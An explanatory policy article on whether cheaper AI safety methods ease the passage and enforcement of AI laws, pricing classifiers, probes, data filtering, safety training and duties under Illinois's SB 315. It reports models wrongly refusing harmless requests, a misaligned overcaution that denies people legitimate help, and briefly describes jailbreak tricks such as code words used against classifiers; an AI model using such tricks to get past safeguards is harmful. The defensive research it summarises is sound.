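# Cheaper AI safety methods as a way to get AI regulation passed and enforced

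## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety methods are techniques for keeping an AI system from doing harm. A developer can shape a model's behavior during training, filter the requests it receives and the answers it gives, or run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves that help people judge its risk. All of these methods cost money. AI regulation requires companies to use such methods or to report on how they use them. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois are examples.

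Some people who work on AI risk think that making safety methods cheaper also makes binding rules easier to pass and enforce. They argue that companies will resist rules less if complying costs them less, and that authorities can carry out more checks if each one costs less. If so, a funder who pays engineers to halve the cost of a safety filter is also helping legislation pass, and legislators' advisers have a reason to follow the engineering. Otherwise, the money might do more good in a regulator's budget.

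### The five links

The argument is a chain:

1. A safety method gets cheaper.
2. Complying with a rule that requires the method costs less.
3. Companies oppose the rule less.
4. The rule passes.
5. The authorities find the rule easier to enforce.

An invented example shows how it is supposed to work. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) spends $100 million a year on the computing that answers its users. It adds a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The filter raises the computing bill by 20%, or $20 million a year. Engineers call this percentage the inference overhead. After some months of work, the developer rebuilds the filter to add only 5%, or $5 million a year.

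The method has become cheaper only if the new filter stops as many dangerous requests as the old one. A filter that costs a quarter as much but misses twice as many attacks is a worse filter at a lower price, so the argument can fail at this step without anyone noticing. The saving may also be short-lived if the next model is capable enough to need a more expensive filter.

Whether the cheaper filter lowers the company's cost of complying with a rule depends on what the rule requires. Much of that cost could come from reports, incident notices or a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own published safety plan requires. The filter would not reduce those costs. A regulator might also respond to the lower price by requiring filters on more products, until the company spends as much as before. The public may be better off, but the company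 would have no new reason to drop its objections.

A legislator can also cut a company's compliance costs by deleting the filter requirement from the bill. A lobbyist may welcome that as much as a cheaper filter, but only the cheaper filter gives the public the same protection at a lower price. The argument covers only that kind of saving, so anyone who sees a less costly bill pass has to check which change lowered the cost.

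Cheaper compliance reduces opposition only when the objection is about cost. A company may also fear lawsuits, disclosure of trade secrets, or that a first law will make a stricter one easier to pass. Some opponents, such as investors and politicians who dislike regulation on principle, would not pay for compliance anyway, and lowering its cost does not address their objections.

The rule then has to pass. A bill that nobody opposes can still fail because it has no sponsor or never gets a vote. A higher level of government can also bar a lower one from legislating, which lawyers call pre-emption. The filter's low cost might even hurt a bill's chances, because legislators may see no need to require the filter if every leading company has already adopted it voluntarily.

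Enforcement can get easier in two ways, the first of which is that a cheaper filter gives companies less reason to cheat. Suppose a company saves *S* dollars a year by switching its filter off, the authorities catch it with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. A company that cares only about money leaves the filter on when *p* × *F* is larger than *S*. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine must be above $200 million for a filter that costs $20 million a year, but only above $50 million for one that costs $5 million. This holds for any rule in force, even one that the whole industry opposed.

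The authorities can also raise *p* by finding a cheaper way to check whether the filter is on and working. This is a separate engineering problem that progress on filters does not solve. If safeguards get cheap but checking stays slow and expensive, *p* stays close to zero and hardly any fine is large enough to deter violations.

### Alignment tax, compliance cost and extra compliance cost

Discussions of the argument tend to slide between three amounts of money.

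The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the money, computing power, time, speed and ability that a developer gives up to make a model safe. It is not a government tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the reference pages of a forum where people discuss AI risk, notes that the word can mislead, since much of what developers give up is their own time, extra computing or lost performance. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. The tax is at its maximum when making a system safe destroys all its usefulness. Most real cases should fall in between, though some methods may improve the product enough to outweigh what the developer gives up, which makes the tax negative.

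The alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the tax further, into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. The importance of each depends on the setting. According to the post *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a loss of performance matters less for an AI system that does safety research inside a laboratory, because the system is not competing in a market, but delay still matters if safety work falls behind the growth of AI abilities.

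The compliance cost is what a company spends on paperwork and product changes to meet a legal rule. The extra compliance cost is the part it would not have spent without the rule.

The invented developer shows how much the three can differ. Its engineers spent $5 million building the original filter. Testing delayed a release, which cost the developer $10 million in sales, and the filter refuses some harmless questions, which loses customers worth another $5 million. A law then requires the filter, along with a yearly report and an audit that together cost $3 million. The developer would have run the filter anyway, under its own safety policy.

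| First-year cost, in millions of dollars | Alignment tax | Compliance cost | Extra compliance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for the filter | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Engineers' work on the filter | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sales lost to the delay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers lost to needless refusals | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Report and audit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 3 |

The alignment tax excludes the report and the audit because they don't change the model, and the compliance cost excludes lost sales because they are not money the company spent. A lobbyist who quoted the $40 million in a hearing as the cost of the law would overstate this company's burden by a factor of more than thirteen.

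If the rebuilt filter, with its $5 million of computing, replaces the old one and the other figures stay the same, the alignment tax falls from $40 million to $25 million and the compliance cost from $28 million to $13 million. The extra compliance cost stays at $3 million because the developer would have paid for the filter without the law. For a rival that would not have run a filter without the law, the whole compliance cost is extra, so the rebuilt filter cuts its extra cost from $28 million to $13 million. A cheaper method can therefore soften opposition from companies that lag on safety, but it does much less for companies that lead, whose objections to the law, if they have any, were never about the price of the filter.

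A rival that adopts the filter voluntarily also cuts its extra compliance cost to the $3 million of paperwork. Getting other companies to copy a safety method is therefore a second way to make a law cheap for them, but the law then changes less of what they do.

### Lowering the tax or paying it

The phrase "alignment tax" is usually traced to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* gives the talk as the first recorded use, but the idea is older. The same entry notes that Christiano credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the EA Forum wiki's *Alignment tax* lists a piece that Yudkowsky published in February 2017 on Arbital, an explanatory website. Some citations date the talk to 2020 because the published version, Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment*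 (2020), came out that April.

In the talk, Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He used "alignment" to mean only that the AI is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. Company researchers soon took up the term "alignment tax". Wiktionary quotes a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, in which Ouyang and colleagues wanted a procedure with no such tax because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

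Christiano set out two responses. Companies, governments and other relevant actors can find the will to pay the tax, for instance by agreeing that nobody will deploy a system until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce the tax by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until those compete with the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted beneath Christiano's note on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, treats improving the ability to pay the tax as strategy and policy work, and reducing it as a job for technical researchers.

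The argument for cheaper methods as a route to regulation combines two responses to the safety tax, the extra cost of making AI safe. One is to make every developer pay the tax, which a law could do, and the other is to reduce it. The argument claims that reducing the tax makes such a law easier to pass. It builds on the original case for the second response, which, as LessWrong explains it, aims to make the extra cost low enough that developers would be willing to pay it. The newer argument adds that developers who would pay willingly have less reason to lobby against a requirement to pay.

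### Karnofsky's version

The clearest recent statement of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He made it in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025 and released in October.

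80,000 Hours sums up Karnofsky's view as saying that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might adopt, prototyping policies that regulators could mandate, and gathering data about what advanced AI can do. Karnofsky's spoken list replaces the prototypes with a "race to the top", in which a company that seems responsible attracts better recruits and so pushes its rivals to compete on safety.

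Karnofsky brings up the prototypes when he discusses responsible scaling policies, documents in which a company matches each dangerous ability with a precaution. For example, if a model could help a random person make a biological weapon, the company promises to make the model hard to trick into helping. Karnofsky helped devise these policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He wanted them to press companies to get their precautions ready and to give regulators something already tried that they could build on, though not copy word for word.

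To explain how a safety method becomes cheap, he compares it to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete on its own. In his account, a company spends heavily at first to make a safeguard work and fix whatever breaks, and ends up with something inexpensive that others can adopt. He says he likes this approach partly because it avoids huge demands that provoke a huge backlash, which is the closest he comes to saying that cheap measures reduce opposition. He also cites campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which food companies quickly pledged to make cheap changes.

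Karnofsky expects cheap measures to spread between companies and prepare the ground for regulation, but he does not predict that a legislature will pass a rule because it is cheap. If political will changes sharply, he thinks the most likely cause will be new evidence, such as a scientific consensus on the risk or an incident that people can trace to AI. He also thinks voluntary measures are not enough. He sees "no way to get to an actual low-level risk from AI" unless government policy plays an important role, since high assurance would require an end to the race between companies and the same rules for all of them. The cheap measures are meant to improve things in the meantime.

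Karnofsky is far from neutral, as he acknowledges. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and one of its founders. His interviewer put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, but *Forbes* estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion in December 2025, according to the news digest Inshorts' *Anthropic's billionaire founders pledge to donate 80% of wealth*. The pledge lessens his personal interest but does not remove it. Karnofsky called the worry about his incentives legitimate and asked listeners to judge his reasoning instead of trusting him. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, has a tie to him too, since its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which he used to run. The argument also suits Anthropic, because a rule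 modelled on its existing policies would cost it little beyond the paperwork.

### The decisions in order

The sections below cover the questions that someone acting on the argument has to settle, in the order they come up. The first two are how to measure what a safety method costs and how to estimate what a particular bill would cost the companies it covers. The next two are whether cost is what the bill's opponents object to and how cheap fixes affected industry resistance in other fields. With those answers, a legislator's adviser can choose between waiting for cheap methods and forcing companies to develop them by a legal deadline, and can decide whether a method that pays for itself needs a law at all. The remaining questions are how much of the burden falls on start-ups and on developers who publish their models for anyone to run, and who pays for the evaluations and audits needed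 to enforce the rule. A research funder can then choose which costs to cut first.

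## Measuring what a safety method costs

The argument for cheaper methods depends on a checkable claim that a method costs less than it used to. Published figures are rarely comparable, because one team reports the extra computing a method needs, another reports the drop in test scores, and each starts from a different model. A developer or funder can fix this by measuring every method the same way.

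### A procedure

A safety method should be measured against the same model with the method switched off and nothing else changed. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before they answer), defines the tax as the drop in the model's reasoning score. If *J*(θ₀) is the score before safety training and *J*(θ) is the score afterwards, the tax is *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ), and there is no tax if the score has not fallen.

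Then record what the method protects against and how often it fails. After that come seven costs.

| Cost | What to record | How to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off training | Computing that goes into building the method | Share of the computing that trained the model |
| Inference overhead | Extra computing per answer | Percentage times the yearly inference bill |
| Added delay per answer | Extra seconds the user waits | Percentage; money only if a trial shows how many users leave |
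| Wrongly refused requests | Harmless requests refused, minus those the baseline refuses | Number of refusals times the average loss from each |
| Lost ability | Scores on benchmarks (standard tests) before and after | Points, or the price of the training that would win them back |
| Staff time | Person-years of work | Person-years times full employment cost |
| Launch delay | Weeks by which the method holds up a release | Weeks times the sales lost in each |

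Most of these fit into one sum:

yearly cost = *U* / *T* + *o* × *I* + *r* × *N* × *v*

*U* is the one-off spending on training, staff and launch delay, and *T* is the number of years the method stays in use. *o* is the inference overhead, and *I* is the yearly cost of answering users. The method wrongly refuses an extra share *r* of the *N* requests that arrive each year, and the company loses *v* on average per refusal. Added delay and lost ability can seldom be converted cleanly into money, so they are better reported beside the total. Unmeasured items should be marked "not measured", because readers take a blank for zero. Like the alignment tax, the sum excludes the cost of any reports and audits that the law requires.

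### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers monitor a chat model's conversations and block those that would help someone make a weapon. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) wrote a plain-language "constitution" listing what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A language model then wrote example conversations of both kinds, and the team disguised many of them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). They trained two smaller models on the results. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the chat model produces it, and can cut it off midway.

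Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing bill and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic noted that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. However, the human attackers spent their more than 3,000 hours trying to break an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The cost figures are for a later version that had been tested only with automated attacks.

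A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code, or to have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. The new classifier worked better but needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

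They had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% of it to a larger one. The new system was 5.4 times cheaper, though a newer version of the larger classifier and better engineering together accounted for a threefold cut. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a much simpler detector that reads the chat model's internal activity. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the cost fell by a further factor of eight.

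The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 system. Its overhead on the chat model is even lower. If the old system added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which roughly agrees with the 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would be a larger percentage of the cost of running a cheaper model.

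The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The new system refused 0.05% of requests to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, over one month, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their rebuilt version of the old system on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

The new system is cheaper than the old one and seems to protect better. Attackers found one serious weakness in it after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system. At the old rate they would have found nearly four, so the improvement is plausible, but it rests on very few discoveries. The results are still good evidence that a safety method can become far cheaper without protecting less.

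### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages the sums over the whole prompt and raises a flag if the average passes a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only this arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

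Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. They also note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving users, in which case a probe would add around 0.01%. Using a probe and sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, gave fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

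The probe alone has an overall error of 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%, but this score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe missed 42% of attacks that an AI had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. On attacks that built up over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% against Flash's 8.7%, and raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. A buyer who compared only price and overall error would not see that the cheaper tool misses about twice as many attacks of some kinds.

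Probes also have a one-off training cost. Prompts to Gemini can run to a million tokens, and training probes on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of the extra cost by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. A word search flagged about 8% of the main collection, the documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. Some versions of the filter removed all of these documents, while others kept those that a small classifier labeled harmless. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on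 filtered and unfiltered text.

Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building and running the filter that used the most computing took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that, and a lighter version took 0.61%. About 70% of the heavier filter's computing went on preparing it, mostly by having a large language model write and label examples, so reusing it on a second model of the same size would take only about 0.25% of the computing needed to train that model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and it adds no computing when the model answers users.

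The filtered models lost little general ability. Four versions averaged between 55.5% and 57.9% on general tests, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model, although all four did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Average scores on questions about dangerous biology fell from about 40% to about 30%. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of material the filter had removed, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. Filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt.

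The 0.83% does not include the expert work behind the filter. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from an existing public collection of labelled papers, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for making that collection and related datasets and tests. A developer filtering a subject with no such collection would have to make one.

### Safety training and lost ability

In safety training, the developer continues to train the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The computing can be very cheap. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in 10 to 15 minutes, using eight chips, but the training made the model less capable.

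The team compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model thinks only that it should not answer, then refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length before refusing. They measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
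| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The measured effect on accuracy depends on the baseline. After SafeChain training, the model was 7 points less accurate than the reasoning model just before safety training, but more than 15 points more accurate than the original model. DirectRefusal erased the entire accuracy gain from reasoning training. It lost about half a point of accuracy for each one-point drop in harmful answers, while SafeChain lost about a quarter of a point.

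Results on two other models varied. On one, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by only one point, but it reduced harmful answers by less than 9 points. On the other, it lowered the score by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers and that large companies use for safety training.

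Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or taking safety examples from the output of an existing reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the methods it reviewed still caused a slight loss.

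### A mathematical account of the tax

Most studies measure the alignment tax by comparing scores before and after safety training. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to define the tax so that developers could predict it. Young treats the *d* activations at one layer of a model as the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space, and assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another. Safety training moves the point by at most a distance *B*, because developers penalise training that changes the model too much.

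The trade-off depends on the angle α between the safety direction and the ability's direction. If they are at right angles, training can make the model safer without touching the ability. For a single ability, the tax rate is

τ = cos² α

so it runs from 0 at right angles to 1 when both directions lie on the same line. If training changes the ability by Δ*C*, the largest possible gain in safety is

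Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

If the angle is 120 degrees, safety and the ability partly conflict, and the tax rate is 0.25. A developer who accepts no loss of ability can set Δ*C* to zero and still gain 0.87*B* in safety. Gaining the remaining 0.13*B*, to reach the maximum of *B*, lowers the ability by 0.5*B*.

The tax rate is flawed because squaring the cosine hides its sign. A rate of 1 can mean that the two directions are opposite, so every gain in safety reduces ability, or that they are the same, so safety training improves ability. Young describes a rate of 1 as always reducing ability, but at an angle of zero the formula makes Δ*S* equal to Δ*C*, and both rise together. A developer who wants to know how safety training will affect ability therefore needs the angle as well as the rate.

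Young also splits the rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + *R*(*d*)

The avoidable part, *R*(*d*), arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap by accident. If *m*′ abilities overlap with safety only in this way, *R* is roughly *m*′/*d*. With 40 such abilities, *R* would be about 0.01 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and about 0.005 in one with 8,000. *R* doesn't shrink in larger models if *m*′ grows as fast as *d*.

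The unavoidable part of the tax, τ₀, comes from the subject matter. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively may use the same skills, and knowledge of advanced chemistry overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. Young predicts that as models grow, the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off. If so, a funder has less reason to pay for reducing the tax on arithmetic and should not expect the tax on chemistry to reach zero.

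Young proposes testing this by measuring the tax on each task in models of different sizes, but has not run the test. The theory assumes small changes to the model and average users, and Young thinks the tax is probably higher for safety that has to withstand attackers. The theory covers only lost ability, not computing bills, staff time or delay.

### From percentages to money

A hypothetical example shows the value of cutting a classifier's overhead from 24% to 1%. A developer spends $100 million a year on computing to answer 10 billion requests, and loses 5 cents on each request it wrongly refuses. Either version of the classifier costs $5 million in staff time to build and lasts a year. The overheads and refusal rates are Anthropic's published figures, and everything else is an assumption.

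| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars (illustration) | 24% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 24 | 1 |
| Wrongly refused requests (0.38% and 0.05%) | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Staff time | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30.9 | 6.25 |

The computing cost falls by a factor of 24, but the total cost falls only by a factor of five, because the engineers cost the same. Cutting the overhead again, from 1% to 0.1%, would save only $0.9 million. At that point, a funder would do more good by publishing a design that other companies can copy.

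Staff time is an even larger share of the cost for small companies. A company with a twentieth of the traffic and the same engineering cost would still pay about $5.1 million, compared with about $6.3 million for the larger one.

### Where the figures mislead

Anthropic measured the cost of its own classifiers, and Google measured the cost of its own probes. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure, because only the companies know what it costs them to produce an answer. For Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues applied estimated costs per token to a sample of real traffic and assumed an efficient set-up. Companies can benefit from a low figure if they want a reputation for safety, or from a high one if they are fighting a bill. An adviser who is given a cost increase as a percentage should ask how much computing each request uses with and without the safeguard, and which model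 and month the figure covers.

The baseline may already include the effects of earlier safety work. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers against a model that had already been through safety training, which blocked 14% of the test jailbreaks without a classifier. The 23.7% is therefore the overhead of adding classifiers to a partly protected model. It leaves out any ability the model lost in the earlier training, and the 0.38-point rise in refusals leaves out the harmless questions the model already refused.

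None of the studies behind these figures estimates the cost of launch delay. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month and had people attack it for about 1,700 hours. The cost of this testing overlaps with the cost of evaluations. A company that can do the testing while an older model is on sale may lose no sales. If a new model expected to earn $300 million a year launched a month late because of the testing, the company would lose $25 million in sales, which is more than the 24% overhead in the example would cost in a year.

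Some of these figures are low because the methods guard against only a narrow set of threats. The 2025 classifiers included here covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the rules from the earlier human attack trials, whose questions also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The 2026 system covers all four kinds of weapon and wrongly refuses 0.05%, so better engineering can widen protection without increasing wrongful refusals. But Google's study covered only cyberattacks and only users' prompts, and the filtering study covered only biology, in small models.

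Averages also don't show which users are affected most. The 2025 classifiers refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other harmless questions, so chemistry students and researchers were affected most. Wrongful refusals can also add up as developers guard against more dangers. If ten separate classifiers each refused a different 0.05% of harmless requests, users would lose 0.5% of them, more than they lost to the first Constitutional Classifiers.

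## Estimating what a bill would cost the companies it covers

A legislator's adviser who knows that a filter costs $5 million a year still does not know what a bill would cost, because many bills never mention filters. They list duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, and lawyers may spend more time on those duties than engineers do. The adviser can price them in five steps:

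1. List every duty in the text, with the companies it binds and the date it starts.
2. Price each duty in staff time, outside fees, computing and launch delay.
3. Subtract whatever the company already does by choice or for another jurisdiction. The remainder is the extra compliance cost.
4. Divide the remainder by the company's yearly revenue.
5. Put expected penalties and liability on a separate line, because a company that complies should pay few penalties.

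Step 3 is the hardest, since nobody can observe what a company would have done without the law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's law on frontier AI, records Anthropic's support. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. That would put the extra cost close to zero. But Anthropic also warned that, without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If that is right, the adviser should subtract only the work that a company would have kept up.

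### The duties in Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

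The duties below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the final version. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the same duties in the signed act.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | What SB 315 requires | Closest earlier duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a plan covering ten topics, such as risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models; review it yearly (from 2028) | California and New York |
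| Transparency report | Publish one with each new or substantially changed model, including summaries of its risk assessments | California and New York |
| Internal-use summaries | Tell the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, about catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | California |
| Incident reports | Report within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger | New York has the same 72 hours; California allows 15 days |
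| Whistleblower channel | Let safety staff report anonymously, update them monthly and brief directors quarterly | California |
| Disclosure statement and fee | File owners and contacts yearly; pay a share of the state agency's costs | New York |
| Audit | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report (from 2028) | None |

The three laws differ in places. New York's threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the other two laws set it at 50 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the laws a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. The second description fits better for estimating costs, because a company can follow the strictest version of each duty everywhere. Only the audit requirement has no counterpart in the other laws.

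Under SB 315, a company's framework has to describe how the company sets its risk thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but the company chooses the thresholds, the response and the safeguards it runs. The company must follow the framework once it is published, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not.

### An illustrative price

The following prices are assumptions, chosen to show the method:

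- A person-year of staff time costs $400,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a policy think tank, used San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000.
- The company releases four models a year and spends half a person-year on each transparency report.
- Starting from nothing, it spends three person-years on the framework, one on incident reporting, half a person-year each on the internal-use summaries and the whistleblower channel, and five weeks on the disclosure statement.
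- A company that already complies in California and New York spends about five weeks per duty adapting its documents to Illinois's wording, and half that on the summaries.
- The auditor charges $2 million, and the company's staff spend two person-years answering the auditor's questions. The fee is a placeholder.
- The state agency spends $2 million a year and splits the bill equally among five developers. The $2 million is what California's Department of Justice expected to spend each year on an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

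| Yearly cost from 2028, in thousands of dollars (illustration) | Starting from nothing | Already complying in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1,200 | 40 |
| Transparency reports | 800 | 40 |
| Internal-use summaries | 200 | 20 |
| Incident reports | 400 | 40 |
| Whistleblower channel | 200 | 40 |
| Disclosure statement | 40 | 40 |
| Agency fee | 400 | 400 |
| Auditor's fee | 2,000 | 2,000 |
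| Staff time for the audit | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 6,040 | 3,420 |

Neither column includes the safety work itself, such as running evaluations or filters. For the company already complying elsewhere, the audit makes up 82% of the extra cost. In 2027, before audits begin, that company would pay only about $0.6 million.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the extra $3.42 million would be 0.005% of it. If the auditor charged $20 million instead of $2 million, the share would rise to 0.03%. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, the original $3.42 million would be 0.7% of revenue.

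A one-month launch delay, at the $25 million used in the earlier example, would cost more than everything in the table. But SB 315 lets a company publish its transparency report on launch day, without waiting for state approval. A company that already writes the same report for California should lose no more time, so an adviser who hears that SB 315 will delay releases should ask which duty would cause the delay.

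Subtracting the work done for other states also makes each of the three laws look cheap, because paperwork that more than one of them requires is left out of each estimate. If Illinois alone repealed its act, the company in the example would save about $3.4 million a year. If all three states repealed theirs, it could save roughly another $2.6 million, less the cost of whatever it kept doing voluntarily. An adviser comparing the set of state laws with a single federal one needs the total for all three. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard only if that standard also required audits.

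### Penalties and liability

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If the company has a 10% chance each year of paying the maximum for a first violation, its expected penalty is $100,000 a year.

These maximums are low compared with the assumed cost of an audit. A company that skipped its first audit would save $2.8 million and risk a $1 million fine. The authorities would easily notice, because the company has to publish the auditor's report, but skipping the audit would save money even if the company were certain to be caught. The calculation changes if the attorney general treats the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, or if the company cares about its reputation. It also changes if audits get cheaper. If an audit cost $0.8 million in total, a company that cared only about money would comply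 the first time.

Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it leaves every other law in place. Someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might cite as evidence that the company broke a promise in its framework. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of that risk yet, so the adviser should enter it as "not estimated" rather than zero.

### What the published estimates measured

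California's official estimates cover only the state's own spending, not what companies would pay. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the Department of Justice would need eight staff for SB 53. By September, legislators had moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs the California Legislature estimated at the low millions of dollars a year.

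They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes probably lowered the companies' costs, but only by weakening the bill.

Two European figures circulate more widely: that the EU's AI Act raises the cost of AI by up to 17%, and that complying costs a smaller company up to €400,000. Both go back to work that Renda, Arroyo and colleagues did for the European Commission in late 2020, published as *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then brought them press coverage. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he wrote that the act would also cut AI investment by almost a fifth.

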